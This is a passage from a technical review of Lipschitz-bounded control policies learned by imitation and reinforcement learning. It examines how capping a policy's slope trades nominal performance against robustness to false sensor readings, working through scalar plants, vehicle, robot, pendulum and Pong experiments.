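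The graph algorithm produced two policies, one with α = 1 and one with α = 0.1. Each was run with accurate measurements and with measurement errors of size up to 0.5. With accurate measurements, the α = 1 policy tracked the reference as well as the expert did, while the α = 0.1 policy tracked it poorly. With errors, the expert and the α = 1 policy both got worse, while the α = 0.1 policy performed almost as it had before, as the Lipschitz bounds would suggest.

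They also plotted R and S against α. As α rises, the regret R falls and the deterioration S rises. Both curves are flat above 0.51, where the constraint no longer binds and the learner recovers the expert, so the regret is zero and the deterioration is the expert's own. Another plot shows R against S. Lower S comes with higher R, and every α above 0.51 gives the same point.

The plotted bounds show the same trends. The deterioration bound is also flat above 0.51, so it must use the learned policy's actual Lipschitz constant, because a formula containing the cap α would keep rising. The calculation of Θ uses the spectral radius of the loop (the largest magnitude of its eigenvalues), which sets C = 1. This is too small for the vehicle, whose distance from the target can grow at first, as the previous section showed. The plotted curves are therefore not guaranteed upper limits, even if they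 lie above the measured R and S.

Al Makdah and colleagues also don't state how they chose the false readings. Their definition of S takes the maximum over starting states but not over the readings, so the plotted deterioration depends on which readings they used. If these weren't the worst possible ones, the true worst-case S lies above the curve, and the gap could vary with α.

The earlier version of the paper includes the same experiment with different settings: a time step of 1, a discount factor of 0.1, and measurement errors of up to 1.25. R again falls and S rises as α increases, until both curves flatten at α = 1.13. That version also reports that, under false measurements, the learned policy with α = 0.3 tracked the reference better than the one with α = 2.

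That comparison comes from a tracking plot, which doesn't show the discounted cost. With these settings, the expert's discounted cost from an initial position error of 1 is about 1.11, and the worst false readings add about 0.05 (own calculation from the stated parameters). No policy can have a lower cost than the expert has with accurate readings, so under the worst false readings a flatter policy could reduce the cost by at most that 0.05, or about 5 per cent, however much better its tracking looks.

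### The robot experiment

The second test uses a robot with two driven wheels, which can roll forwards and turn but can't slide sideways. Its state is its position in the plane and its heading, and its actions are forward speed and turning rate. The task is to move a point, fixed 0.15 ahead of the robot's centre, to the origin. Using this point makes the problem tractable, because the point can move in any direction and its motion is linear in suitable variables. The expert solves a linear-quadratic problem for the point and converts the answer into speed and turning rate. The conversion assumes that the robot turns very little within each time step of 0.01.

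The expert's Lipschitz constant is 16.65, much larger than the vehicle's, and most of it comes from turning. The robot has to turn quickly to move the point sideways by a small amount, so a sideways position error of 1 changes the turning rate by 8.4, while a forward error of 1 changes the speed by only 1.25 (own calculation). A cap of 0.5 therefore restricts steering far more than speed.

Al Makdah and colleagues learned one policy with α = 50, which reproduced the expert, and one with α = 0.5, which had a visible learning error. They started the robot at position (1, 1) with a heading of 180 degrees. With accurate readings, the α = 50 policy followed the expert's path and the α = 0.5 policy took a different path towards the target. When they repeated the run with errors of up to 0.7 in the position readings and up to one degree in the heading readings, the expert and the α = 50 policy did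 worse, while the path of the α = 0.5 policy hardly changed.

A position error of 0.7 can change the expert's turning rate by 5.9, whereas no combination of the allowed errors can change the capped policy's action by more than 0.35. The heading error matters much less. (Both figures are own calculations.)

The evidence for this robot is more limited than for the vehicle, with paths from only one starting state and no curves of R or S. Theorem III.6 doesn't cover this robot, because it requires a cost that is zero at only one state. This robot's cost is zero whenever the chosen point is at the origin, whatever the robot's heading.

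The stated parameters imply that false readings raise the expert's cost surprisingly little. From the illustrated start, the expert's discounted cost is 8.20, and the worst position errors of size 0.7, repeated at every step, add about 0.12. A robot that stays parked has a cost of 8.61, only 5 per cent more than the expert's (own calculation). With a discount factor of 0.8 and steps of 0.01, the cost covers little more than the first tenth of a second, before even the expert has moved far. The paths in the figure continue for much longer, so the cost, which is the quantity the theorem bounds, barely reflects the differences between them.

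### What the user pays under attack

A user whose sensors are under attack pays more than the deterioration. From any starting state, the whole cost is

cost under attack = expert's cost + extra cost of the learned policy + extra cost of the false readings.

The last two parts are at most R and S, respectively. A policy that "remains almost the same" under false readings has a small last part, but its total may still exceed the attacked expert's. Al Makdah and colleagues plot R and S but not this total, so a user can't use their curves to choose a cap for a given level of attack.

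The scalar plant allows a complete comparison. The next table uses starting states between −1 and 1, measurement errors of up to 0.2, and the policy u = −αx for each Lipschitz cap α (own calculation). The bounds include the repaired Θ and omit the unproved leading α.

| Cap α | Bound on R | True R | Bound on S | True S | Worst cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 5.22 | 0.24 | 1.70 |
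| 0.40 | 5.70 | 0.04 | 4.03 | 0.29 | 1.78 |
| 0.30 | 11.3 | 0.15 | 3.08 | 0.32 | 1.93 |
| 0.20 | 17.4 | 0.40 | 2.20 | 0.33 | 2.19 |
| 0.15 | 20.6 | 0.61 | 1.75 | 0.32 | 2.39 |

The two bounds move in opposite directions, as Al Makdah and colleagues describe. But as the cap tightens, the true deterioration first rises from 0.24 to 0.33, because a sluggish policy takes longer to correct the errors that false readings cause, and then falls. Every capped policy in the table performs worse than the expert with accurate readings and deteriorates more with false ones. S drops below the expert's value only for caps under about 0.07, where R is about 1.2.

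So on this plant the curve of R against S has a different shape from the one in the vehicle experiment. R and S still conflict at the extremes, because only the expert's policy has zero regret and its S is 0.24, so no policy can bring both to zero. Between the extremes, though, tightening the cap can make both worse.

The ranking by total cost depends on the size of the attack. With measurement errors of up to 0.2, the expert has the lowest cost in the table even under attack. The policy u = −0.2x has a lower cost than the expert only when errors can exceed 0.57, over half the largest starting deviation (own calculation). If the errors are smaller than that, the cap raises cost both in normal operation and under attack.

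On plants where S falls with the cap, tightening the cap slightly may improve robustness more than it harms nominal performance. Just below α*, the regret grows with the square of α* − α, as the step from 0.51 to 0.40 in the table suggests. If S falls in proportion to α* − α, then for a linear-quadratic expert some cap just below α* must reduce the worst cost under attack (own derivation). The curves for the vehicle don't show how far this reduction extends because they omit the total.

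### Why opposing bounds don't prove a tradeoff

In the table, the bound on S falls from 5.22 to 2.20 while S rises. S never comes close to the bound, so we can't infer how S changes from how the bound changes. The bound on R does move in the same direction as the true regret, but this is because the expert is optimal and the capped policies move steadily away from it.

A proof of the tradeoff would have to show that any policy with a deterioration below some level s has at least some positive regret, and that this minimum grows as s shrinks. Theorem III.6 gives no lower bound on either R or S, so Al Makdah and colleagues' case for the tradeoff rests on their measured curves, which come from one vehicle model with two sets of parameters.

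## When a flatter policy is more robust and when it is less

The curves that Al Makdah and colleagues measured on their vehicle don't apply to every plant, because the effect of a Lipschitz cap depends on how the plant behaves when the policy does little. To illustrate this, consider three scalar plants that follow x' = ax + u, with the stage cost x² + u², no discounting and the policy u = −k(x + δ), whose Lipschitz constant is k. Without control, the plant with a = 0.8 drifts back to the target, the plant with a = 1 (an integrator) stays where it is, and the plant with a = 1.2 moves away from the target, with its deviation growing by 20 per cent per step.

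### Three plants

An error of up to ζ in a reading shifts the next state by up to kζ, and every later step multiplies that shift by a − k. The shifts from all past errors add up to at most

kζ(1 + |a − k| + |a − k|² + …) = kζ/(1 − |a − k|),

which is the worst long-run displacement. With accurate readings, the cost of returning from x = 1 is

(1 + k²)(1 + (a − k)² + (a − k)⁴ + …) = (1 + k²)/(1 − (a − k)²).

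The table compares the LQR gain on each plant with a much lower one (own calculation, as are all figures for these plants).

| Plant | Gain k | Worst displacement | Cost with accurate readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.8 | 0.46 (LQR) | 0.70ζ | 1.37 |
| a = 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.33ζ | 1.98 |
| a = 1 | 0.62 (LQR) | 1.00ζ | 1.62 |
| a = 1 | 0.10 | 1.00ζ | 5.32 |
| a = 1.2 | 0.79 (LQR) | 1.34ζ | 1.95 |
| a = 1.2 | 0.30 | 3.00ζ | 5.74 |

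The tradeoff appears only on the stable plant, where a flatter policy has a higher cost in normal operation but reduces the harm from false readings. On the integrator, flattening the policy more than triples that cost without reducing the harm. On the unstable plant, it increases both.

For gains between 0 and a, the displacement formula can be rewritten as

ζ[1 + (a − 1)/(k + 1 − a)].

The second term is negative for a stable plant (a < 1), zero for an integrator (a = 1) and positive for an unstable plant (a > 1). Raising k moves a nonzero term closer to zero, so a cap that lowers k decreases the term for a stable plant and increases it for an unstable one.

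A constant sensor error explains why. Suppose the sensor reads too high by ζ. An integrator stops moving only when the action is zero, which happens when the *reading* is zero, so the state comes to rest at −ζ under any stabilising gain. The stable plant also pulls the state back towards the true target, so the state settles closer to that target under a weak policy. The unstable plant pushes the state further away, so a weak policy needs a larger deviation before its correction balances the push.

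The scalar plant in the earlier sections, with a = 0.9, is also stable, yet its deterioration S at first rose as the cap tightened. Unlike the long-run displacement, S includes the transient from the starting state. The displacement on that plant falls from 0.84ζ at the expert's gain to 0.67ζ at a gain of 0.2.

### The smallest gain that stabilises

The unstable plant needs a gain k above a − 1 = 0.2 for deviations to shrink. At 0.2 a deviation stays the same size, and below that it grows. As k falls toward 0.2, the displacement rises steeply, to 5ζ at k = 0.25 and 21ζ at k = 0.21.

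The limit also applies to nonlinear policies. If two states are a distance d apart, the plant alone spreads them to 1.2d in one step, and a policy with a Lipschitz constant of at most α can reduce that gap by at most αd. If α is below 0.2, the gap grows at every step, so the two trajectories can't both converge to the target.

Keeping the state inside a given region takes a higher gain than stability alone. If the readings can be wrong by up to 0.5 and the state must stay within 2 of the target in the long run, the gain k must be at least about 0.27.

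An engineer who knows a can check these limits before choosing a cap, but a learner who has only the expert's recordings can't, even for a plant with one state variable, x' = ax + bu, where b is also unknown. Under the expert's gain of 0.79, 41 per cent of a deviation remains after each step both when a = 1.2 and b = 1 and when a = 0.8 and b is about 0.5, so the recorded states and actions are identical. Cutting the gain to 0.3 raises the worst displacement from 1.34ζ to 3ζ on the first plant, which is unstable without control, but lowers it from 0.66ζ to 0.43ζ on the second, which is stable. The learner therefore may not be able to tell from the demonstrations alone whether a tighter cap will make the closed loop more or less robust.

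### Persistent errors and random ones

These displacements assume the worst-case errors, which are constant when the gain is below a. Sensor noise that varies independently from step to step partly cancels out, so a flatter policy looks much better under it. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the state's typical (root-mean-square) deviation is σk/√(1 − (a − k)²). The gain reductions in the table lower it from 0.49σ to 0.14σ on the stable plant, from 0.67σ to 0.23σ on the integrator, and even from 0.87σ to 0.69σ on the unstable plant.

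A low gain averages many readings, which reduces noise but not bias. A flatter policy can therefore do better than a steeper one in a test with random errors, even on a plant where an attacker or a badly calibrated sensor would do more damage to the flatter policy. The vehicle experiment may have this weakness, since it is unknown how its false readings were chosen.

### How discounting hides slow damage

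On the integrator, a constant bias drives the state to the same wrong value under every stabilising gain, but more slowly under a flatter policy. Because a discounted cost gives less weight to later errors, this delay makes the flatter policy appear more robust.

Let the integrator start at the target, where the cost would be zero with accurate readings, and let every reading be too high by 1. The total discounted cost is:

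| Discount factor γ | k = 0.1 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.93 | 3.74 |
| 0.99 | 86.7 | 97.7 |

The flatter policy looks four times as robust with γ = 0.82, but its advantage is 11 per cent with γ = 0.99. The relative advantage shrinks because the flatter policy's saving comes from an early lead and never exceeds about 12.4, while the total grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

The 2021 vehicle test, where velocity and position form a chain of two integrators along each axis, uses the smaller discount factor. That factor gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ), or about 5.6 steps (0.56 seconds). The expert needs about 4 seconds to remove 63 per cent of a deviation (own calculation from the stated parameters). The measured deterioration therefore mostly reflects the first moments of an attack, when the attack has had little effect on a policy that barely reacts.

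On an unstable plant, the discounted cost can be finite even when the policy fails to stabilise the plant. With a = 1.2 and k = 0.15, the deviation grows by 5 per cent at every step, but at γ = 0.82 the cost from x = 1 is only 10.7. With γ = 0.15, even the optimal gain is only 0.19, too low to stabilise the plant. Theorem III.3 excludes such cases by requiring γ to be close to 1.

### Pushes on the plant

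By contrast, a flatter policy is less robust to process disturbances on all three plants. Disturbances of at most W per step add up to a displacement of at most W/(1 − |a − k|). Cutting the gain as in the first table raises this bound from 1.5W to 3.3W on the stable plant, from 1.6W to 10W on the integrator and from 1.7W to 10W on the unstable plant.

Most machines face both kinds of trouble. For gains between 0 and a, the worst displacement under measurement errors and pushes together is

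(kζ + W)/(1 − a + k),

and it falls with a flatter policy only if W is less than (1 − a)ζ. On the stable plant, pushes larger than a fifth of the measurement error are enough to make the steeper policy better. On an integrator any push at all is enough.

Making the same policy more robust can therefore mean raising its gain or lowering it, depending on what it has to resist. On the stable plant, the linear policy that minimizes the ratio of the combined energy of the state and action to the energy of the pushes has a gain of 0.8, well above the LQR's 0.46. A Lipschitz cap lowers the gain instead, so one number isn't enough for a drone that has to resist both wind and a falsified position signal.

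### Delays

Real readings arrive late, and a high-gain policy overshoots when it corrects strongly based on an old reading. The examples with the three plants did not show this weakness because each policy acted on the current state.

On the unstable plant with no extra delay, any gain between 0.2 and 2.2 gives a stable loop. If each reading is one step old, the upper limit drops to 1. It drops to 0.57 with two steps of delay and 0.37 with three, and with five steps no constant gain stabilises the plant. The expert's gain of 0.79 therefore stabilises the plant with one step of delay but not two, whereas a gain of 0.3 still does so with three.

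The next table shows how one step of delay affects errors and cost on this plant. The policy takes no action at the first step, before any reading has arrived.

| Gain k | Displacement, no delay | Displacement, one step | Cost, no delay | Cost, one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 1.34ζ | 6.57ζ | 1.95 | 7.97 |
| 0.50 | 1.67ζ | 2.25ζ | 2.45 | 4.63 |
| 0.30 | 3.00ζ | 3.00ζ | 5.74 | 8.10 |

Without the delay, every reduction in gain makes both measures worse. With the delay, capping the gain at 0.5 improves both, but capping it at 0.3 loses much of the improvement in robustness and all of the improvement in cost. The cap helps here because the expert designed its policy for a plant without the delay. An expert who knew about the delay would have chosen a lower gain or used its past actions to predict the current state.

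### What feedback cannot do

Control theorists have known versions of these limits for decades. Engineers describe a linear loop by its response to errors that oscillate at a single frequency. The noise amplification T is the ratio of the plant's response to the measurement error. The sensitivity S (unrelated to the deterioration S) is the factor by which feedback multiplies the plant's response to a push. At every frequency S + T = 1, so the two can't both be close to zero.

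For very slow errors on the scalar plant,

T = k/(1 − a + k) and S = (1 − a)/(1 − a + k).

Cutting the gain from 0.46 to 0.1 on the stable plant lowers T from 0.70 to 0.33 and raises S from 0.30 to 0.67, which trades one kind of robustness for the other. On the unstable plant, cutting the gain from 0.79 to 0.3 changes T from 1.34 to 3 and S from −0.34 to −2. T and S still sum to 1, but both grow in magnitude.

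Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, explain the limits with a stick balanced on the palm of a hand. The upright stick is unstable, and a small tilt grows as eᵖᵗ, with a larger growth rate p for shorter sticks. If the eyes and brain take τ seconds to respond, every stabilising controller amplifies errors at some frequency by at least

e^(τp).

The proof treats T as a function of complex frequency. For the controller to stabilise the stick, T must equal 1 at the growth rate p. The delay contributes a factor of e^(−τp) there, so the rest of T must equal e^(τp). In a stable loop, the rest of T can't be larger at p than its maximum over real frequencies. The delay doesn't change the size of an oscillation at those frequencies, so T itself must reach e^(τp) at one of them or come arbitrarily close.

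Leong and Doyle use an arm of 3.25 kg, a stick of 0.1 kg and a typical visual delay of 0.3 seconds. For an effective stick length of 1 metre, their formula gives a minimum amplification of 2.6. Increasing the delay to 0.5 seconds raises it to 4.9, and halving the stick's length instead raises it to 3.9. Seeing only the midpoint of the longer stick raises it to about 16, because some motions of the stick hardly move that point (own calculation from their formula). They note that anyone can check the pattern with an extendable pointer.

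The minimum holds for every controller, including the expert, so a Lipschitz cap can't lower it. On the discrete plant with a = 1.2, the corresponding minimum is 1.2 with current readings and 1.44 with readings one step old (own derivation). The gain k = 1.2 attains the minimum for current readings, so the policy most robust to the worst measurement errors is steeper than the LQR.

Leong and Doyle also describe a "waterbed effect" on unstable plants, where a small T over one range of frequencies forces a larger T over another. The random errors above are an example. Cutting the gain from 0.79 to 0.3 lowers T from 0.56 to 0.16 for errors that alternate in sign at every step, but raises it to 3 for constant errors. The effect doesn't occur on a stable plant, where a policy that ignores its readings has T = 0 at every frequency.

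The limits also seem to matter for controllers that learn from data. In *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained controllers to balance a simulated pole from camera images, and hid the upper part of the pole to lower the highest visible point. In their discrete-time version of the limit, the minimum amplification is about 2.1 when the lowest 90 per cent of the pole is visible and 3.9 when only 70 per cent is (own calculation from their formula). Both reinforcement learning and a classical robust controller built on a model fitted to data needed more data and performed worse as more of the pole was hidden. Noisier position estimates also did more harm when less of the pole was visible. The experiment varied the sensing without capping the policy's slope, so it tests the limits but not the effect of flattening.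 Xu and colleagues also point to similar bounds for plants with several inputs and outputs, and for nonlinear controllers that change over time.

### Several state variables

A real machine can have stable, neutral and unstable directions at once, and a single Lipschitz cap applies to all of them. Suppose the stable and the unstable scalar plants are combined into one system, each with its own action. The expert's gain is 0.46 on the stable plant and 0.79 on the unstable one, so its Lipschitz constant is 0.79. If the demonstrations spread evenly in all directions, the best linear policy under a cap of 0.5 keeps the stable plant's gain at 0.46 and cuts the unstable plant's gain to 0.5. The cap therefore has no effect on the stable plant, where a lower gain would reduce the effect of false readings, and lowers the gain on the unstable plant, where this does harm (own calculation).

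Lowering the cap on the Lipschitz constant eventually flattens the policy along the stable direction too, but with a cap of 0.2 the policy could no longer stabilize the unstable direction. Separate caps for the two directions would solve the problem, and rescaling the state variables would have a similar effect. Both require knowing which direction is unstable, which the expert's recordings may not show.

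The 2021 vehicle has no unstable direction, and its two integrators per axis add something that a single integrator lacks. Suppose the position reading is off by δₚ and the velocity reading by δᵥ, both constant. The vehicle can rest only where its velocity and its action are both zero, which leaves its position wrong by

−δₚ − (kᵥ/kₚ)δᵥ,

where kₚ and kᵥ are the gains on position and velocity. The displacement depends only on the *ratio* of the gains. With evenly spread demonstrations, a cap scales both gains down by the same factor, so the final displacement doesn't change. For the stated parameters the ratio is about 3.2, so a velocity error does over three times as much lasting damage as a position error of the same size.

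Oscillating errors affect the capped policy more because scaling down both gains reduces the vehicle's damping. Under the expert, an oscillating error in the position reading moves the vehicle by at most 1.03 times the error's size. Under a policy with the same gains scaled down to α = 0.1, the factor reaches about 1.9 for oscillations that take about 40 seconds each (own calculation; the parameters imply an expert constant of 0.52, slightly above the reported 0.51). A cost horizon of 0.56 seconds is too short to capture the effect of such a slow attack. Over a long run, the policy that looked more robust in the experiment would be more vulnerable to this attack.

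In several dimensions, controllability (how well the actions can move each state variable) and observability (how well the measurements determine each one) also matter. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied this mainly for adversarial pushes, using linear policies designed for a chosen level of attack. When the policy reads the state exactly, the paper's upper bound on the extra cost in normal operation grows as controllability gets worse. Its lower bound grows with how strongly pushes can move the expert's closed loop.

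Lee and colleagues tested the pattern on two integrators in a chain, varying how strongly the velocity feeds into the position. When the link is weak, the actions barely affect the position, and a position sensor reveals little about the velocity. As the link weakened, the gap in normal cost between the ordinary and robust policies widened, and poor controllability and poor observability compounded each other. On a pole with a single visible point, the tradeoff became more severe as that point moved down. Because the attacker in these tests pushes the plant, the results don't predict what a Lipschitz cap does under false sensor readings. They do support the more general lesson from the scalar plants that how much normal performance a robust policy gives up depends on the plant and on where the disturbance enters.

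## Experiments with neural network policies

Engineers can calculate the worst false readings exactly for a scalar plant, but researchers have to search for them when a neural network makes a simulated robot walk, so an experiment shows only the damage that the search found. Most of the experiments below measure the return, the total reward over an episode, so higher is better.

### Behaviour cloning

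Wu and colleagues tested a Lipschitz bound in plain imitation learning. They used reinforcement learning to train an expert for each of four simulated tasks: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a humanoid, and a cart that balances a pole. They recorded 100 trajectories from each expert and cloned it with both an ordinary network and the weight-normalised network described earlier. Each reading could be wrong by up to 0.03 on the robots and 0.1 on the cart.

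The false readings came from random noise, a neural network trained to change the policy's action as much as possible, and an attack that learns to estimate the long-run return and picks readings that lower it. The table gives average returns with accurate readings and with the most damaging of the three kinds of false readings.

| Task | Target bound | Plain, accurate | Bounded, accurate | Plain, attacked | Bounded, attacked |
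|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 50 | 3,340 | 3,330 | 889 | 1,094 |
| Walker2D | 30 | 4,378 | 4,370 | 1,394 | 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,399 | 5,313 | 2,348 | 3,548 |
| CartPole | 10 | 483 | 473 | 186 | 207 |

The bound reduced the normal return by at most about 2 per cent and raised the return under attack on all four tasks, by between 11 and 63 per cent (own calculation). The return under attack measures the total, which the curves for the 2021 vehicle left out. The bounded policy still lost a great deal of its return when attacked, including two thirds of its normal return on the hopper.

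Wu and colleagues also varied the target. Lower targets generally reduced the drop in return under attack, but very low ones hurt performance with accurate readings. Very high targets gave a policy much like the plain clone.

Returns vary widely between episodes. The bounded walker's return under attack has a mean of 2,268 and a standard deviation of 1,689, which suggests that it fell early in some episodes and kept walking in others. If the 300 episodes behind each average were independent, the hopper's gain of 205 would be about five standard errors. But each attack used only four trained attackers. If all the variation came from differences between attackers, the gain would be only 0.6 standard errors for the hopper, 0.8 for the walker, 1.4 for the humanoid and 2.7 for the cart (own calculation). The true figures probably lie between the estimates these two assumptions give.

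Wu and colleagues also chose their final policies in a way that makes the normal returns look better than an engineer should expect. They scored each policy every 1,000 steps during 500,000 steps of training and kept the best of about 500 versions. The score is presumably the return in the simulator, since they explain the selection by saying that behaviour cloning ignores the reward. An engineer who has only recordings can't measure that return. Simchowitz and colleagues saw closed-loop performance get worse while the error on held-out demonstrations fell, and picking the best version by return would hide such a decline. Both kinds of clone went through the same selection, so the comparison between them suffers less than the absolute numbers.

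A third method, a form of the local smoothing described earlier, did no better than plain cloning in most cases, with returns under attack of 873, 1,379, 2,430 and 177. However, it used a penalty weight of 0.1, while the Lipschitz target ranged from 5 to 50 depending on the task, so local smoothing might have done better with similar tuning.

### How strong the attacks were

On the three robots, the attack targeting the action did far more damage than the one targeting the return. The return-based attack lowered the plain walker's score only from 4,378 with accurate readings to 4,377, and on the humanoid it did less damage than random noise.

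This is the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found on their walker, where the return-based attack did far more damage. The policies differ, so the results don't have to agree, but a poorly trained attacker would explain the result. The attack depends on a good estimate of the return, and under the settings Wu and colleagues report, it had only about 102,000 simulated steps to learn one, a tenth of what each expert had for training (own calculation). The "worst-case" returns in the table are the worst of three attacks, one of which seems to have failed on two of the robots, and a better attacker could push them lower.

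On CartPole, the bounded policy's advantage depended strongly on the attack. Under the attack on the action, the bounded policy earned 301 and the plain one 195, a difference of 106. Under the attack on the return, they earned 207 and 186, a difference of 21. A Lipschitz bound limits how much a perturbation can change the action, which is what the first attack tries to increase, so that attack is the one most likely to make the bound look effective.

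### What the certificate guarantees

Wu and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage any attacker can do. For a stochastic policy, L measures how fast the action probabilities change with the reading. The distance between two sets of probabilities is their total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences and never more than 1.

A false reading of size ζ changes the action probabilities by at most Lζ. If each step's reward lies between 0 and R_max, the future return after any action lies between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ), so the changed probabilities at one step cost at most LζR_max/(1 − γ). Adding up the discounted losses over all steps gives another factor of 1/(1 − γ):

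loss of return ≤ R_max Lζ/(1 − γ)².

No policy can lose more than R_max/(1 − γ), the largest possible return. The certificate is therefore informative only if Lζ is below 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 0.1, L has to be below 0.1.

The CartPole policy is far from this. Its target network bound is 10, which becomes L = 20 for two actions under the conversion that Wu and colleagues prove. The certificate then allows a loss 200 times larger than the largest possible return (own calculation).

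A more careful argument gives a better formula. Run the policy twice with the same random events, once with accurate readings and once with false ones. At each step the two runs choose the same action with probability at least 1 − p, where p is the largest change in the action probabilities. The rewards can differ only after the runs have disagreed at least once, which gives

loss of return ≤ R_max p/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γp)].

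This never exceeds the largest possible return. The bound on the conversion from scores to probabilities can also be tightened. With two actions and a network bound of 10, a reading error of 0.1 then changes either probability by at most 0.46. Even so, the improved certificate guarantees only about 1 per cent of the largest possible return (own derivation). In the experiment, the bounded policy kept 44 per cent of its normal return under the worst attack.

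For deterministic policies, which Wu and colleagues used on the robots, the certificate is

Lζ/(1 − γ) · [L_r + γR_max L_P/(1 − γ)],

where L is now the policy's ordinary Lipschitz constant and L_r is that of the reward. L_P limits how fast the probabilities of the next state change with the state and action, again in total variation. The simulators for these robots have no randomness in their dynamics. Two slightly different actions lead to two slightly different next states, each with probability 1, and the total variation between those outcomes is 1 however close they are. So L_P is infinite and the certificate doesn't apply to the robots in the experiment (own derivation). The bound by Al Makdah and colleagues avoids this because it measures how far apart the next states are, but it has to assume that the closed loop is stable.

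Like the deterioration S, the certificate leaves out the imitation error, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

### Imitation with a learned reward

Generative adversarial imitation learning trains two networks against each other. A discriminator learns to tell the expert's states and actions from the policy's, and the policy, called the generator, learns by trial and error to fool it. During training, unlike in behaviour cloning, the policy visits the states that its own mistakes lead to.

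*On the Benefits of Inducing Local Lipschitzness* (2021) adds a penalty that makes both the policy and the discriminator locally Lipschitz. It also argues, with a proof and experiments, that a locally Lipschitz discriminator is enough to produce a locally Lipschitz policy. The discriminator serves as the policy's reward, and a reward that changes gradually between neighbouring states creates less incentive for very different actions in those states.

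The resulting policies performed significantly better than those from the existing method on simulated walking robots when noise corrupted the observations. This result doesn't show how the policies would perform against an attacker or with a biased sensor.

### A pendulum trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the remaining experiments use policies learned from rewards. They can show how a Lipschitz bound affects a neural network in a closed loop, but not how it affects one when demonstrations are scarce.

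Barbara and colleagues trained policies to swing a pendulum up and hold it upright. The reward penalises the angle, the speed and, slightly, the torque. The best policy for this task switches abruptly between full torque in opposite directions, so a tight Lipschitz bound should reduce performance. A policy built from Sandwich layers with a bound of 4 nevertheless scored −157 with accurate readings, compared with −153 for an unbounded network.

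With readings 0.1 seconds old, the bounded policy could still hold the pendulum upright, but the unbounded one no longer could. The same happened under an attack of size 0.11, although the bounded policy then wobbled slightly around the upright position. Averaged over ten trained policies for each setting, robustness improved steadily as the bound tightened, until a bound of 3 made the closed loop worse again.

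Barbara and colleagues attribute that reversal to the sharp switches that the task requires. The instability of the upright pendulum may be a second reason. On the unstable scalar plant with a = 1.2, the worst displacement under false readings is 10ζ at a gain of 2, 1.2ζ at a gain of 1.2 and 3ζ at a gain of 0.3 (own calculation). Flattening a policy that reacts too strongly therefore improves its robustness at first, then reduces it if taken too far. The unbounded pendulum policy can reverse its torque after a tiny change in the reading, so it starts out much steeper than is best for robustness.

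These attacks are more convincing than those on the walking robots because they targeted the reward directly. The simulator is differentiable, so a program can calculate how each false reading affects the later reward. The attacker used gradient descent to choose the readings in four successive windows of 50 samples. This method could still have missed worse sequences, especially ones in which a small error in one window sets up a fall in the next.

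### Pong and the choice of layer

Barbara and colleagues also trained policies to play the video game Pong from greyscale images. Scores range from −21 (every point lost) to 21 (every point won). They compared an ordinary convolutional network, a type designed for images, with networks using four kinds of Lipschitz layer, and recorded the smallest average attack that made each policy lose the game. The estimated slope in the table is the steepest response a search found, so it is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

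| Layer | Certified bound | Estimated slope | Score, accurate images | Attack size that beats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 4.16 | 17.5 | 183 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| Sandwich | 20 | 12.4 | 20.2 | 99.2 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 43.3 |
| Cayley | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 154 |
| Cayley | 20 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 129 |
| Almost-orthogonal | 20 | 7.62 | −9.28 | – |
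| Almost-orthogonal | 100 | 17.4 | 8.85 | 42.3 |
| Spectral normalisation | 20 | 6.05 | −18.7 | – |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 |

With Sandwich layers and a Lipschitz bound of 20, the policy matched the ordinary network's score and withstood attacks about five times larger. Tightening the bound to 10 lowered the score by 0.7 points and at least doubled the attack size the policy could withstand. At a bound of 5, both the score and the attack size it could withstand fell.

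With spectral normalisation at a Lipschitz bound of 20, the policy lost almost every point in Pong. Its estimated slope was 6.05, close to the 6.90 of the Sandwich policy that scored 19.5. Policies about this flat can evidently play well, but training with spectral normalisation failed to find one.

Similar estimated slopes don't imply similar robustness either. The almost-orthogonal policy with a bound of 100 and the Cayley policy with a bound of 20 have estimated slopes of 17.4 and 16.6, but the Cayley policy withstood attacks three times as large. This is partly because the test measures how much disturbance makes a policy lose, and a policy that normally wins by 9 points needs less than one that normally wins by 20.

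The policies with Lipschitz bounds scored lower partly because they were harder to train. Those with tighter bounds learned more slowly, and those with spectral normalisation or almost-orthogonal layers learned extremely slowly. Barbara and colleagues say that their Sandwich policies with a bound of 5 may not have finished training. All the networks also used default training settings chosen for the ordinary network. More computation or better settings might therefore raise the lower scores.

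The attacks on Pong are weaker evidence than those on the pendulum. The game isn't differentiable, so the attacker tried to change the policy's output as much as possible in each frame, regardless of the effect on the score. When the puck is at the far side of the screen, a wrong paddle movement may not affect the score at all. An attacker that concentrated on the moments before a return might win with much smaller changes. The figure of more than 200 therefore shows that one kind of attack failed up to that size, but it is weak evidence about the smallest attack that could succeed.

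The gain in robustness also depends on the type of perturbation. Compared with the ordinary network, the best Sandwich policy withstood Euclidean attacks more than ten times as large, attacks with a separate limit on each pixel 5.5 times as large, and uniform random noise 1.9 times as large (own calculation). It makes sense that the gain is largest for Euclidean attacks, since the policy's certified bound is Euclidean.

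### Certifying single actions

Pong has a small set of possible actions, and a network for such a game usually gives each action a score. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, use these scores to certify individual decisions. Their network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the infinity norm, so changing every pixel by at most ζ changes every score by at most ζ. The best action's score can fall by at most ζ and the runner-up's can rise by at most ζ, so the policy's choice can't change if the gap between them exceeds 2ζ.

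Robustness here depends on the size of the gap between scores relative to the Lipschitz constant, not on the constant alone. Dividing every score by 10 reduces both the gap and the constant tenfold and leaves every choice unchanged. The training therefore rewards large gaps as well as correct choices.

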